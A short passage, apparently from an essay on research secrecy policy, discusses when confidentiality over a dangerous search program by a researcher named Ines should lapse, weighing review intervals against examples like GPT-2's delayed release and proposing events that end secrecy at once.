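Ines could set a date on which the secrecy lapses unless a panel agrees to renew it. A fixed end date would not suit her search program, which may be as dangerous in a year as it is today. The ten years that officials normally allowed for classified information would be far too long between reviews in AI, where OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months after announcing it. Even a yearly review can be too slow. Schrottenloher published circuits much like Google's after two months, so with only a yearly review,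 the secrecy would have continued for another ten months without benefit. The panel should therefore also name events that would end the secrecy at once, such as independent publication or a leak to attackers.
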